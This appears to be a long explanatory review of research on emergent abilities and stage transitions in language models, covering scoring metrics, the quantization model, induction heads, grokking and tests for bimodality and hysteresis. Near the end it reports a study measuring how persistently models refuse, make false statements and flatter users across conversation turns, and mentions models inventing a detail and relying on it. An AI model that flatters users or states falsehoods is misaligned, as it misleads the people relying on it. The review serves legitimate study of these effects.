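Partial credit makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how models improve, but less so for someone worried about a hazardous capability, because an attack that fails at its last step may do no harm. The slides for ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) express doubt that many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of each token. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric may depend on what people value.

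Suppose an attack on a network has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time succeeds in 11 percent of its attempts, and one that completes each step 95 percent of the time succeeds in 60 percent. The fivefold increase in successful attacks is real for the network's owner, even though skill at each step grew only modestly.

The owner can still use the smoother measure, because success at individual steps may show progress while complete attacks are rare. But multiplying the step rates can badly understate the danger if the model can recover from mistakes. If the model with an 80 percent success rate per step notices each failure and gets one independent second try, its rate rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Its chance of completing the attack then rises from 11 to 66 percent, even though it is no better at any single attempt.

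### Disagreements about fact and about the word

Part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. The imaginary models in the table meet Wei and colleagues' definition, since their exact-match score goes from practically zero to 61 percent as they grow. They don't meet Schaeffer and colleagues' definition, which also requires the change to be sharp and unpredictable, because someone who knew p and L could have predicted the scores. Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, and call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

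Other researchers call any ability emergent if the model was not explicitly trained to have it, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes, and such an ability could grow at any speed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong metric but rises steadily on a finer one. No experiment can answer that, because researchers could agree on every measurement and still define emergence differently.

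A single example can mix up different kinds of jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates emergence with models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. This is a jump in elicitation, or how well users draw out a model's abilities, and it can happen without any change in the model.

Both sides accept that some scores rise steeply and that the loss often improves earlier. Their factual disagreement is about how often a continuous measure of the ability stays flat and then rises. The arithmetic results support Schaeffer and colleagues, because small GPT-3 models had partial skill that exact-match scoring hid. The exam results support Du and colleagues, although the answer format may explain some of the delay before scores rise. Neither group tested whether a model could remain at an intermediate level of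 skill, so their curves cannot distinguish a stage transition from an acceleration.

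## Do networks learn in separate steps while their average error falls smoothly?

A network's loss usually falls smoothly as the network trains or grows. This is not strong evidence of gradual learning, because the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and averaging can smooth out sudden changes. The average score of many learners, for example, rises smoothly even if each learner improves in a jump, as long as the jumps come at different times. In 2023 a group at MIT proposed that a network acquires each skill whole, and that its smooth loss curve is the sum of many small steps.

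### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions. Predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a capital city, and a network either has each one or lacks it. They call such a unit a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one and some more. Finally, the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. If k = 1 is the most used quantum, k = 2 the next, and so on, the share of predictions that call for the k-th is

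p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive constant, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that call for a quantum the network lacks. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation. The integral of k^−(1+α) from n to infinity is n^−α / α, so

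L(n) − a ∝ n^−α

This is a scaling law in which the loss above the floor a falls smoothly as a power law, even though the network learns each quantum in one step.

With α = 1, p_k is 0.61/k². The most used quantum is needed for 61 percent of predictions, the next for 15 percent and the tenth for 0.6 percent. After the network learns 10 quanta, 5.8 percent of predictions still need one it lacks, and after 100 quanta, 0.60 percent do. If b − a = 1, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the excess loss roughly tenfold, from 0.058 to 0.0060. The 11th quantum removes about 9 percent of the remaining excess loss and the 101st only about 1 percent, so the steps soon become too small to see in the average. But on the few predictions that need the 101st quantum, the loss drops from b to a at once.

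Michaud and colleagues relate n to network size and the amount of training data, both of which developers control. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, a network trained on a hundred times as much data learns ten times as many quanta and has a tenth of the excess loss.

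The model allows for both kinds of curve found in BIG-bench. Scores jump at a particular size when a test depends on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies, and improve gradually when it depends on quanta scattered along the list. Someone who knew how often a skill is needed to predict text could in principle predict the size at which it appears.

### A task built from separate steps

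Michaud and colleagues invented a task called multitask sparse parity to check that the mechanism can work. The network receives a string of 600 bits. The first 500 indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the other 100 are random. Each subtask depends on its own fixed set of three of the random bits. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which three bits matter for each subtask. Some subtasks come up far more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4.

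On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Wider networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The measured exponents didn't always match the theory. For training time, the theory predicted that the loss would fall with an exponent of about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected.

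The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can arise from separate steps. It is poor evidence that language models learn this way, because parity is unusual in that partial knowledge doesn't help. A network that has found two of the three bits still does no better than chance, since the third bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. In language, partial knowledge is often useful. A model that has learned only that capitals tend to be large cities already predicts them better than chance, and it can improve as it learns more.

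### Searching for the steps in language models

Michaud and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of open language models, recording the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for versions with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The losses did not form two clusters, as they would if each prediction depended on one quantum with the same a and b. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes.

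The proposed explanation borrows a distinction from genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many. A prediction may likewise be monogenic, depending on one quantum, or polygenic, depending on many that are learned at different model sizes. This makes the hypothesis consistent with smooth curves but hard to refute, since a curve of any smoothness fits if enough quanta contribute. Even the sharp drops may be noise, because there was only one trained model of each size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and write that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account.

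They next tried to identify individual quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so an algorithm grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

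If the size of a group reflects how often a quantum is needed to predict text, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08, based on the scaling law for the Pythia models, where α is about 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This match is weak support, because the same method gave −1.1 on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4. The researcher also chooses how many groups the algorithm returns, so its 400 groups are no evidence that the model has 400 skills, or that its skills are separate at all.

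Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, drop the assumption that each prediction depends on one skill. They split up the loss by prediction and also by direction of movement in the space of parameters. When training moves the parameters by a small amount Δθ, the loss on example x changes by approximately

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for that example, and the b are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each term is the part of the change in loss that comes from movement along one of these vectors. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If carrying a digit in addition relies mainly on one direction, the loss on all sums that require carrying should fall along that direction at the same time, even if other improvements hide this in their total loss.

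The researchers tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions in the answer, but no group had much more than half of its digits involving a carry. When they grouped the digits by their loss along each direction, 97 percent of the digits in the purest group involved a carry. More than a third of these groups changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, while none of the groups from the ordinary loss curves did. The researchers then trained a network with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and examined 26 directions. For 22 of them, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

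This is better evidence of hidden structure than the gradient groups, because the method found the carries without any information about which sums required them. But it doesn't establish that the hidden changes are discrete. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle S-shaped curve has such a point. For each direction, they also leave out the tokens whose loss rises along it, which removed almost half of the tokens in the addition experiment and slightly more than half in the Wikipedia experiment. They say how best to choose the directions is still an open question. The method also requires saving copies of the model very often, which would be expensive for large models.

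### Smooth parts can give the same total

A smooth average may also conceal nothing but smooth parts. Suppose that no skill arrives whole, and that the excess error on the k-th skill instead shrinks as e^(−p_k t) over t training steps. Frequently used skills improve faster, but all of them improve gradually. The average excess loss is then

Σ_k p_k × e^(−p_k t)

By step t, the network has almost eliminated its error on skills whose frequency p_k is far above 1/t, and has hardly begun to improve on skills whose frequency is far below it. The boundary between these groups lies at a k proportional to t^(1/(1+α)). The average excess loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the skills beyond that boundary, so it falls as t^(−α/(1+α)).

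Michaud and colleagues derive the same exponent for training time by assuming that each skill is learned all at once. With α = 1, the excess loss falls tenfold in both versions when training lasts a hundred times longer. Researchers cannot tell the two versions apart from the shape of the average loss curve, so the evidence has to come from curves for individual skills.

The size of the units matters as well. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues study a simple network that learns 32 tasks, each made up of many features of decreasing importance. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones, where

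usefulness = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within it

In their main experiment, the importance of a task's j-th feature is proportional to 1/j². Learning the top feature removes 61 percent of the loss on the task, learning the top two removes 76 percent, and learning the top three removes 83 percent. The features are separate units, but a wider network does each task somewhat better than a narrower one, so a test of the whole task would show gradual improvement. Quanta could therefore exist and still be far smaller than the abilities that testers care about.

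### Skills that depend on one another

In the quantization model, frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns its skills. Its proposers suspected that a hierarchy, in which some skills build on others, might be more realistic. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, work out a version of this. They estimate the time a network needs to learn a unit as

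T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of examples that call for the unit and κ is the difficulty of learning it, given what the network has already learned. Raising a number to the eighth power, for example, is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can square, because squaring three times gives the same result. A rare skill can therefore arrive before a common one if its prerequisites are in place.

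They tested the idea with parity tasks. With 64 unconnected tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. In another version, the answer was 0 if two parities were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the parities can be sure of the answer when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. The loss on one such task did level off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the other parity. A test of such a task would show performance improving in steps, with a lasting plateau between them.

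The order of learning also depended on the data. When examples of a combined task were only 1.1 times as common as examples of its component, the networks learned the component first. When the combined examples were five times as common, the networks learned most of the combined tasks first. A developer who changes the mixture of training data may therefore change which skill a model learns first.

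Minniti and colleagues also trained a small language model to write numbers in words, and found 13 units by analyzing its saved copies. The units' combined learning curve looked step-like, even though the method didn't force it to. But a finer setting produced 22 units, so the count depends partly on the researcher's choices. The method also assumes that each example either uses a unit or doesn't. Minniti and colleagues have not tested it on ordinary text, and they leave open whether complex skills develop gradually.

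The best evidence on the order in which larger language models learn skills comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested copies of ten open models saved during training, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and noted when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task.

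The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models. Copying came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a composite task no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it learned the composite task before one component, and in three cases before both.

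These results show the order in which models acquire skills, but not whether they acquire each skill suddenly. A model that learns gradually would also reach a given score, such as 80 percent, on some tasks before others. It would tend to reach that score later on tasks that combine several skills, because the success rates of the steps multiply, as in exact-match scoring. For example, a model that succeeds 85 percent of the time on each of two steps has passed 80 percent on both, but scores only about 72 percent on the task that combines them.

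The agreement between models also depends on the threshold. When the researchers set it at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own low best score without being able to do the task usefully. This is plausible, but it means that the models agree more on when skills become usable than on when they begin to develop.

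The researchers could also predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change over training without using its scores on that task. They recorded the model's typical internal activity on each task, then estimated the composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predicted accuracy was off by about 11 percentage points on average. The error rose to about 24 points when they used only simple tasks, so component skills alone did not predict accuracy on a composite task well. The method also records activity only on prompts that the model answered correctly. It can therefore be used to reconstruct how a model learned a task, but not to warn of an ability that no available model has yet.

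Skills can also interfere with each other, which conflicts with a model in which networks only add skills. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then brought it back briefly. Small networks learned some of the task each time but lost it when training on the common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it each time the task returned. The researchers then added new tasks at set frequencies to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

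Kangaslahti and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their Wikipedia network. Movement along one direction improved predictions for nouns that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", but worsened predictions for similar-looking nouns in lists. Adding up individual skills therefore at best approximates what a network can do.

### What changes inside before behaviour does

Even a sudden change in behaviour might follow a gradual, measurable change inside the network. The early evidence for this comes from small networks whose mechanisms researchers could work out.

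*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how language models come to use patterns from earlier in a text. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reads "Mrs" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

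*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Their ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct word about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed during the same period.

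Olsson and colleagues checked that the change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training process, and they saw the same change when they trained some small models on different text. They also compared the loss on each word in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. When a word was repeated but followed by a different word than it had been earlier in the paragraph, the model had become worse at predicting that next word. The average loss does not show this side effect of the new skill.

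An induction head relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that passes on information about the previous word. Kendiukhov reports that these previous-word heads develop before the induction heads do. They are therefore a precursor, but someone who didn't already know how induction heads work would have no reason to treat them as one.

#### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on examples outside the training set, long after a network has got every training example right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low.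 After about 10,000 passes through the training set, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

By examining the finished network, the researchers worked out its method. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For every possible answer c, it then computes a score of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but for any single k, some wrong answers score 0.998. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five.

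Nanda and colleagues could then measure this mechanism at earlier points in training. They computed the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, to see how well the new mechanism worked alone, and again with only those five removed, to see how well the network did without it. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped in a third period, when training removed the memorized parts.

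This is the clearest example of gradual internal progress before a sudden change in behaviour. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from a complete mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Someone training a second network on the same problem could look for similar frequencies from the start, but someone waiting for an unfamiliar ability would not know what to track.

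Grokking also depends on the training setup. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it did not occur without regularization, a pressure that favours simpler solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which researchers could produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the network's initial parameters. The delay and the jump are therefore not fixed features of learning modular addition, and a large language model that learns arithmetic from varied text may not show either.

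#### Stages in the geometry of the loss

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much room a network's parameters have to change before the loss rises noticeably, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. If a network has one parameter w and its loss above the minimum is w², that loss stays below 0.0001 while w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range is ten times as wide. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the range shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) for w² and ε^(1/4) for w⁴. This exponent, written λ, is called the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that more parameter changes leave the loss nearly unaffected, and researchers also read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

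There is a theoretical reason to expect λ to change in steps. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data, prefers the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln(n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that, although nothing about either solution has changed. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, however, and how far the comparison holds is still unclear.

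The researchers estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the curve of λ levelled off, and then looked for changes in what the model did:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts each word from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
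| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms the heads that pass on the previous word |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to use earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Repeat runs from different random starting points divided into similar stages. Each stage is a stretch of training between points where a curve is flat, and identifying such stretches is a weaker claim than identifying a stage transition. The experiment did not test whether the states between stages are unstable, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual.

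In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism also began passing information to one another during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where the heads directed their attention. As with grokking, the researchers had identified these heads from their later role, but measuring λ did not require this knowledge. In a second network, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples, λ also marked periods when performance kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

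But λ does not identify what has changed. Hoogland and colleagues had to use separate tests to look for an explanation of each stage, and they found none for the last one. They also have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in ability. They expect only major developments, such as learning to use earlier text, to stand out in a measurement of the whole network. They point to later work that gives a more detailed picture by applying the measure to parts of a network and to particular kinds of text. These narrower measurements might reveal a narrow hazardous skill, but only if someone had already chosen text that requires it.

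## Which signs of a stage transition have been found in language models?

Researchers often describe the formation of induction heads and similar changes during training as phase transitions, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses it for any abrupt change in a behaviour or measurement. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses the stricter definition from physics, under which a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and finite systems typically change smoothly. A stage transition is different from both. A finite network could go through one, and the catastrophe flags are the way to test whether it does.

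Researchers have looked mostly for the flags that discriminate least:

| Flag | Tested on language models? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Yes | Found, but between saved copies that are far apart |
| Bimodality | Yes, across repeated training runs | Found for several narrow skills in small models |
| Inaccessibility | Partly, on artificial English | Runs settled only at the extremes |
| Hysteresis | No full test | Behaviour persists within conversations, which memory could explain |
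| Divergence | Not deliberately | One result has the expected form |
| Anomalous variance | Not directly | Some runs swing between two grammatical rules |
| Divergence of linear response | No | None |
| Critical slowing down | No | Indirect evidence from very small networks |

### Sudden jumps

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the correct number stayed very small and then jumped from one saved copy of the model to the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump was not an artifact of right-or-wrong scoring. But most of the copies are 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion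 tokens, apart, so the probability could have risen steeply but smoothly between them.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) has the same difficulty. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, a measure of the internal states jumped between steps 256 and 512, but the developers saved no copy of the model between those steps. A second internal measure changed over the same part of training without a jump.

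### Bimodality across training runs

Psychologists look for bimodality by testing many children once. Researchers can do the equivalent with neural networks by training the same design many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and often the order of the data. In the experiment with reset language models, Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of scores on MMLU. They also trained hundreds of small networks from scratch.

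In their main task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size, varying the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers. The smallest networks all failed. From two heads or three layers upwards, the scores split into a high and a low cluster, and larger networks were more often in the high cluster.

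The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent also rose more gradually, except between two and three layers. It seems that learning the skill abruptly becomes possible at some minimum size, and that the chance of learning it grows gradually beyond that size.

A rising chance can look like a jump to someone who trains one model of each size. Suppose that the chance of acquiring a skill is 5 percent for a small model, 30 percent for a medium one and 80 percent for a large one, and that a model either scores 90 percent or zero. The average scores are then 4.5, 27 and 72 percent. A developer with one run per size will most often see this:

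| Small | Medium | Large | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 53% |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 6% |

In the remaining 5 percent of cases, the small model already has the skill. Two developers using the same methods could therefore report jumps at different model sizes, and a third could report that the skill never appears.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a failed test. If each training run has a 20 percent chance of acquiring a skill, a single run misses it 80 percent of the time, and five runs all miss it 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). It takes 14 runs to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5 percent. Testing one finished model more thoroughly does not reduce this uncertainty, which is about what the next training run will produce.

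Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks at each size on a counting task. When they connected the scores of networks with the same random seed across sizes, some curves rose steadily and others jumped. They picked the most extreme curves, and the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in a larger network. Even so, the curves show how easily a single run per size can mislead. On the same task, the average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider because the share of successful runs changed, even though the successful runs kept improving.

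The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure instead of right-or-wrong scoring. For addition, they took the highest loss on any digit of each answer and averaged it over the test problems. The runs still formed clusters, though in the counting task the failing cluster was more spread out. In the MMLU experiment, the distribution of ordinary training loss across runs had a single peak, so the clusters did not reflect a general difference between good and bad runs. The split depended on the training data and model size. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the training mixture, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero, and with more than 20 percent, all 80 reached about the level of guessing or better. Models three times as large did so consistently with only 10 percent.

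In their third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both of two possible rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary. The test used sentences for which the rules give different questions. Moving the main auxiliary, which is correct, turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 networks with six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored zero, and their losses also formed separate clusters. The scores of networks with three layers formed one cluster around 70 percent.

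One cluster in the middle becomes two at the extremes, as divergence predicts. Depth would be the splitting variable, and the mixture of training sentences, which affects the choice of rule, would be the normal variable. Zhao and colleagues do not interpret the result this way. Testing this interpretation properly would require tracking the clusters across many combinations of depth and mixture.

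Bimodality alone cannot rule out an acceleration, because if runs improve smoothly but steeply at different times, most will end with scores near the bottom or the top. Baherwani and colleagues found that runs of the same size learned the number task at very different times. Such differences in timing are less likely to explain the bimodality in the addition networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained until they had mastered the training problems, than in the reset language models, which were retrained only briefly.

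Whether runs form clusters also seems to depend on the skill. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs across the same five sizes on standard multiple-choice tests and found that runs of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two unusual runs. No comparable study of frontier models appears to exist, and training a frontier model dozens of times would be prohibitively expensive.

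### Does a middling score last?

A saved copy of a model that consistently scores 50 percent is not evidence against inaccessibility, because a saved copy cannot change. The proper test is to continue training the model at the same size on the same data and see whether an intermediate score lasts. The data should be a fixed set that the model goes through repeatedly, because adding new text would increase the amount of data, which is itself a control variable.

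Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, came close to this test with the question task. They trained six-layer networks for 300,000 steps on fixed sets of 100,000 sentences, using five mixtures of sentence types and 50 seeds for each. Every 2,000 steps they measured accuracy on sentences where the two rules disagree. All the runs that became stable ended at either 0 or 100 percent accuracy, which means each followed a single rule. In the other runs, accuracy kept rising and falling, and the less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied either rule.

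This is the best evidence of inaccessibility in a language model so far, though the model had a vocabulary of only 72 words. Part of the swing in accuracy may come from the scoring. If a network's preferences for the two rules are almost equal, a slight shift can flip many answers at once, so accuracy swings widely while the preference barely changes. Tracking the difference in probability between the two answers would show whether the preference itself rarely takes intermediate values.

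Intermediate scores may also be stable in some networks. The three-layer networks that clustered around 70 percent might have stabilized there, but final scores alone cannot show whether they were still changing when training ended.

A sharper experiment would take one saved copy of a model with a middling score, train many duplicates of it on the same data in different orders, and see whether their scores stay together or separate towards the extremes. Researchers would need to keep the size of the training steps constant. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of training, and a score can then last only because the network has almost stopped changing. No published study appears to have done this experiment with a language model.

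### Hysteresis during training

A curve of skill against model size cannot show hysteresis, whatever its shape, because the models are trained separately and don't affect one another. Testing for hysteresis requires raising and lowering a setting on a single network without resetting its parameters.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, ran half of a hysteresis test on small networks that predict one number from two others. They raised a penalty on large parameters step by step until the networks stopped making useful predictions. When each network started from the previous network's parameters, it kept working at penalties where some freshly started networks failed. Near the critical penalty, some fresh networks worked and others failed. Performance therefore depended on a network's history as well as on the penalty, as hysteresis requires. But they did not lower the penalty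 again, and some of the fresh networks may just have needed more training.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests why a network might stay in a poor state for so long. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, and this randomness eventually pushes the network over the barrier between the poor state and a better one. In this account, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step). If a network escaped after 1,000 steps, doubling the batch size at the same learning rate would raise the wait to about a million steps. The theory comes from a minimal model, and its predictions for standard grokking tasks still need testing.

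No published study appears to have moved a setting up and down while training a language model. The question task would suit such a test because researchers could gradually raise and then lower the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule.

### Hysteresis within a conversation

A finished model has a history within a conversation, because it reads the earlier turns before each answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this history affects refusals, false statements and flattery of the user. It treated a conversation as a chain that is in one of two states at each turn, such as refusing or answering.

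On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90 percent of the time if they had just refused, and 33 percent of the time if they had just answered. Persistence is measured by adding the chances of staying in each state, here 0.90 for refusing and 0.67 for answering, which gives 1.57. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference. The average over six datasets was 1.31, with the highest values for refusals and the lowest for false statements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved largely alike.

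The persistence could also arise without memory. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory would tend to treat similar questions alike. Shuffling the questions weakened the persistence, which fits both explanations. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

Other experiments show more directly that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations that went badly, with one of the model's earlier answers changed. In 63.7 percent of the selected conversations, at least one such change improved the result. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes models that invented a detail in one turn of a mathematics problem and relied on it in later turns. Some recovered when the researchers removed the models' own answers from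 the conversation.

But memory can create hysteresis in a learner without two stable states. Suppose a hint gets stronger from level 1 to level 5 and then weaker again, and a learner answers correctly when the average of the present and previous levels is above 2.8. On the way up, the average at level 3 is 2.5, so the learner gets it wrong and first answers correctly at level 4. On the way down, the average at level 3 is 3.5, so the learner still answers correctly. If the tester asks one more question at level 3, the average is 3 in both directions and the difference disappears, whereas it would remain if the learner had two stable states. A hysteresis test in a conversation therefore needs to repeat each level before moving to the next.

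*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows the effect by giving an agent an artificial mood that carries over from turn to turn. The area between the mood's downward path and its recovery was zero when the mood did not carry over, 4.36 with a simple form of carryover and 21.19 with the most sluggish form.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) looks for abrupt changes in the outputs of Pythia, Mistral and Llama 3 models as a number in the prompt changes, among other settings. Raising and then lowering such a number in small steps within one conversation, with pauses, would be close to the balance-beam test for children. No test of this kind appears to have been published for any skill.

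### Fluctuations, small pushes and slow recovery

The swings in Qin and colleagues' networks resemble anomalous variance, but they come from runs that never settled, while anomalous variance is a temporary increase around a change. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) studied a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. The dispersion of its word counts (how much they varied) shifted at about the same point as its vocabulary, around steps 230 to 250. This suggests that the text reorganized quickly as real words appeared. But the variety of words in a text is different from the fluctuation of a skill over repeated tests.

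To test for divergence of linear response, researchers would have to apply the same small push at many points in training and see whether its effect peaks near the jump. Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and forced as many as 16 of its attention heads to attend to the same words as in the next copy, which recovered most of the improvement. This identifies a mechanism behind the skill, but it doesn't test for divergence, because the push was not small and they applied it at only one point in training.

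Critical slowing down has some theoretical support. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a very simple learner in which memorizing and generalizing solutions exchange stability at a critical point. Near that point, training can stay close to an almost stable solution for arbitrarily long.

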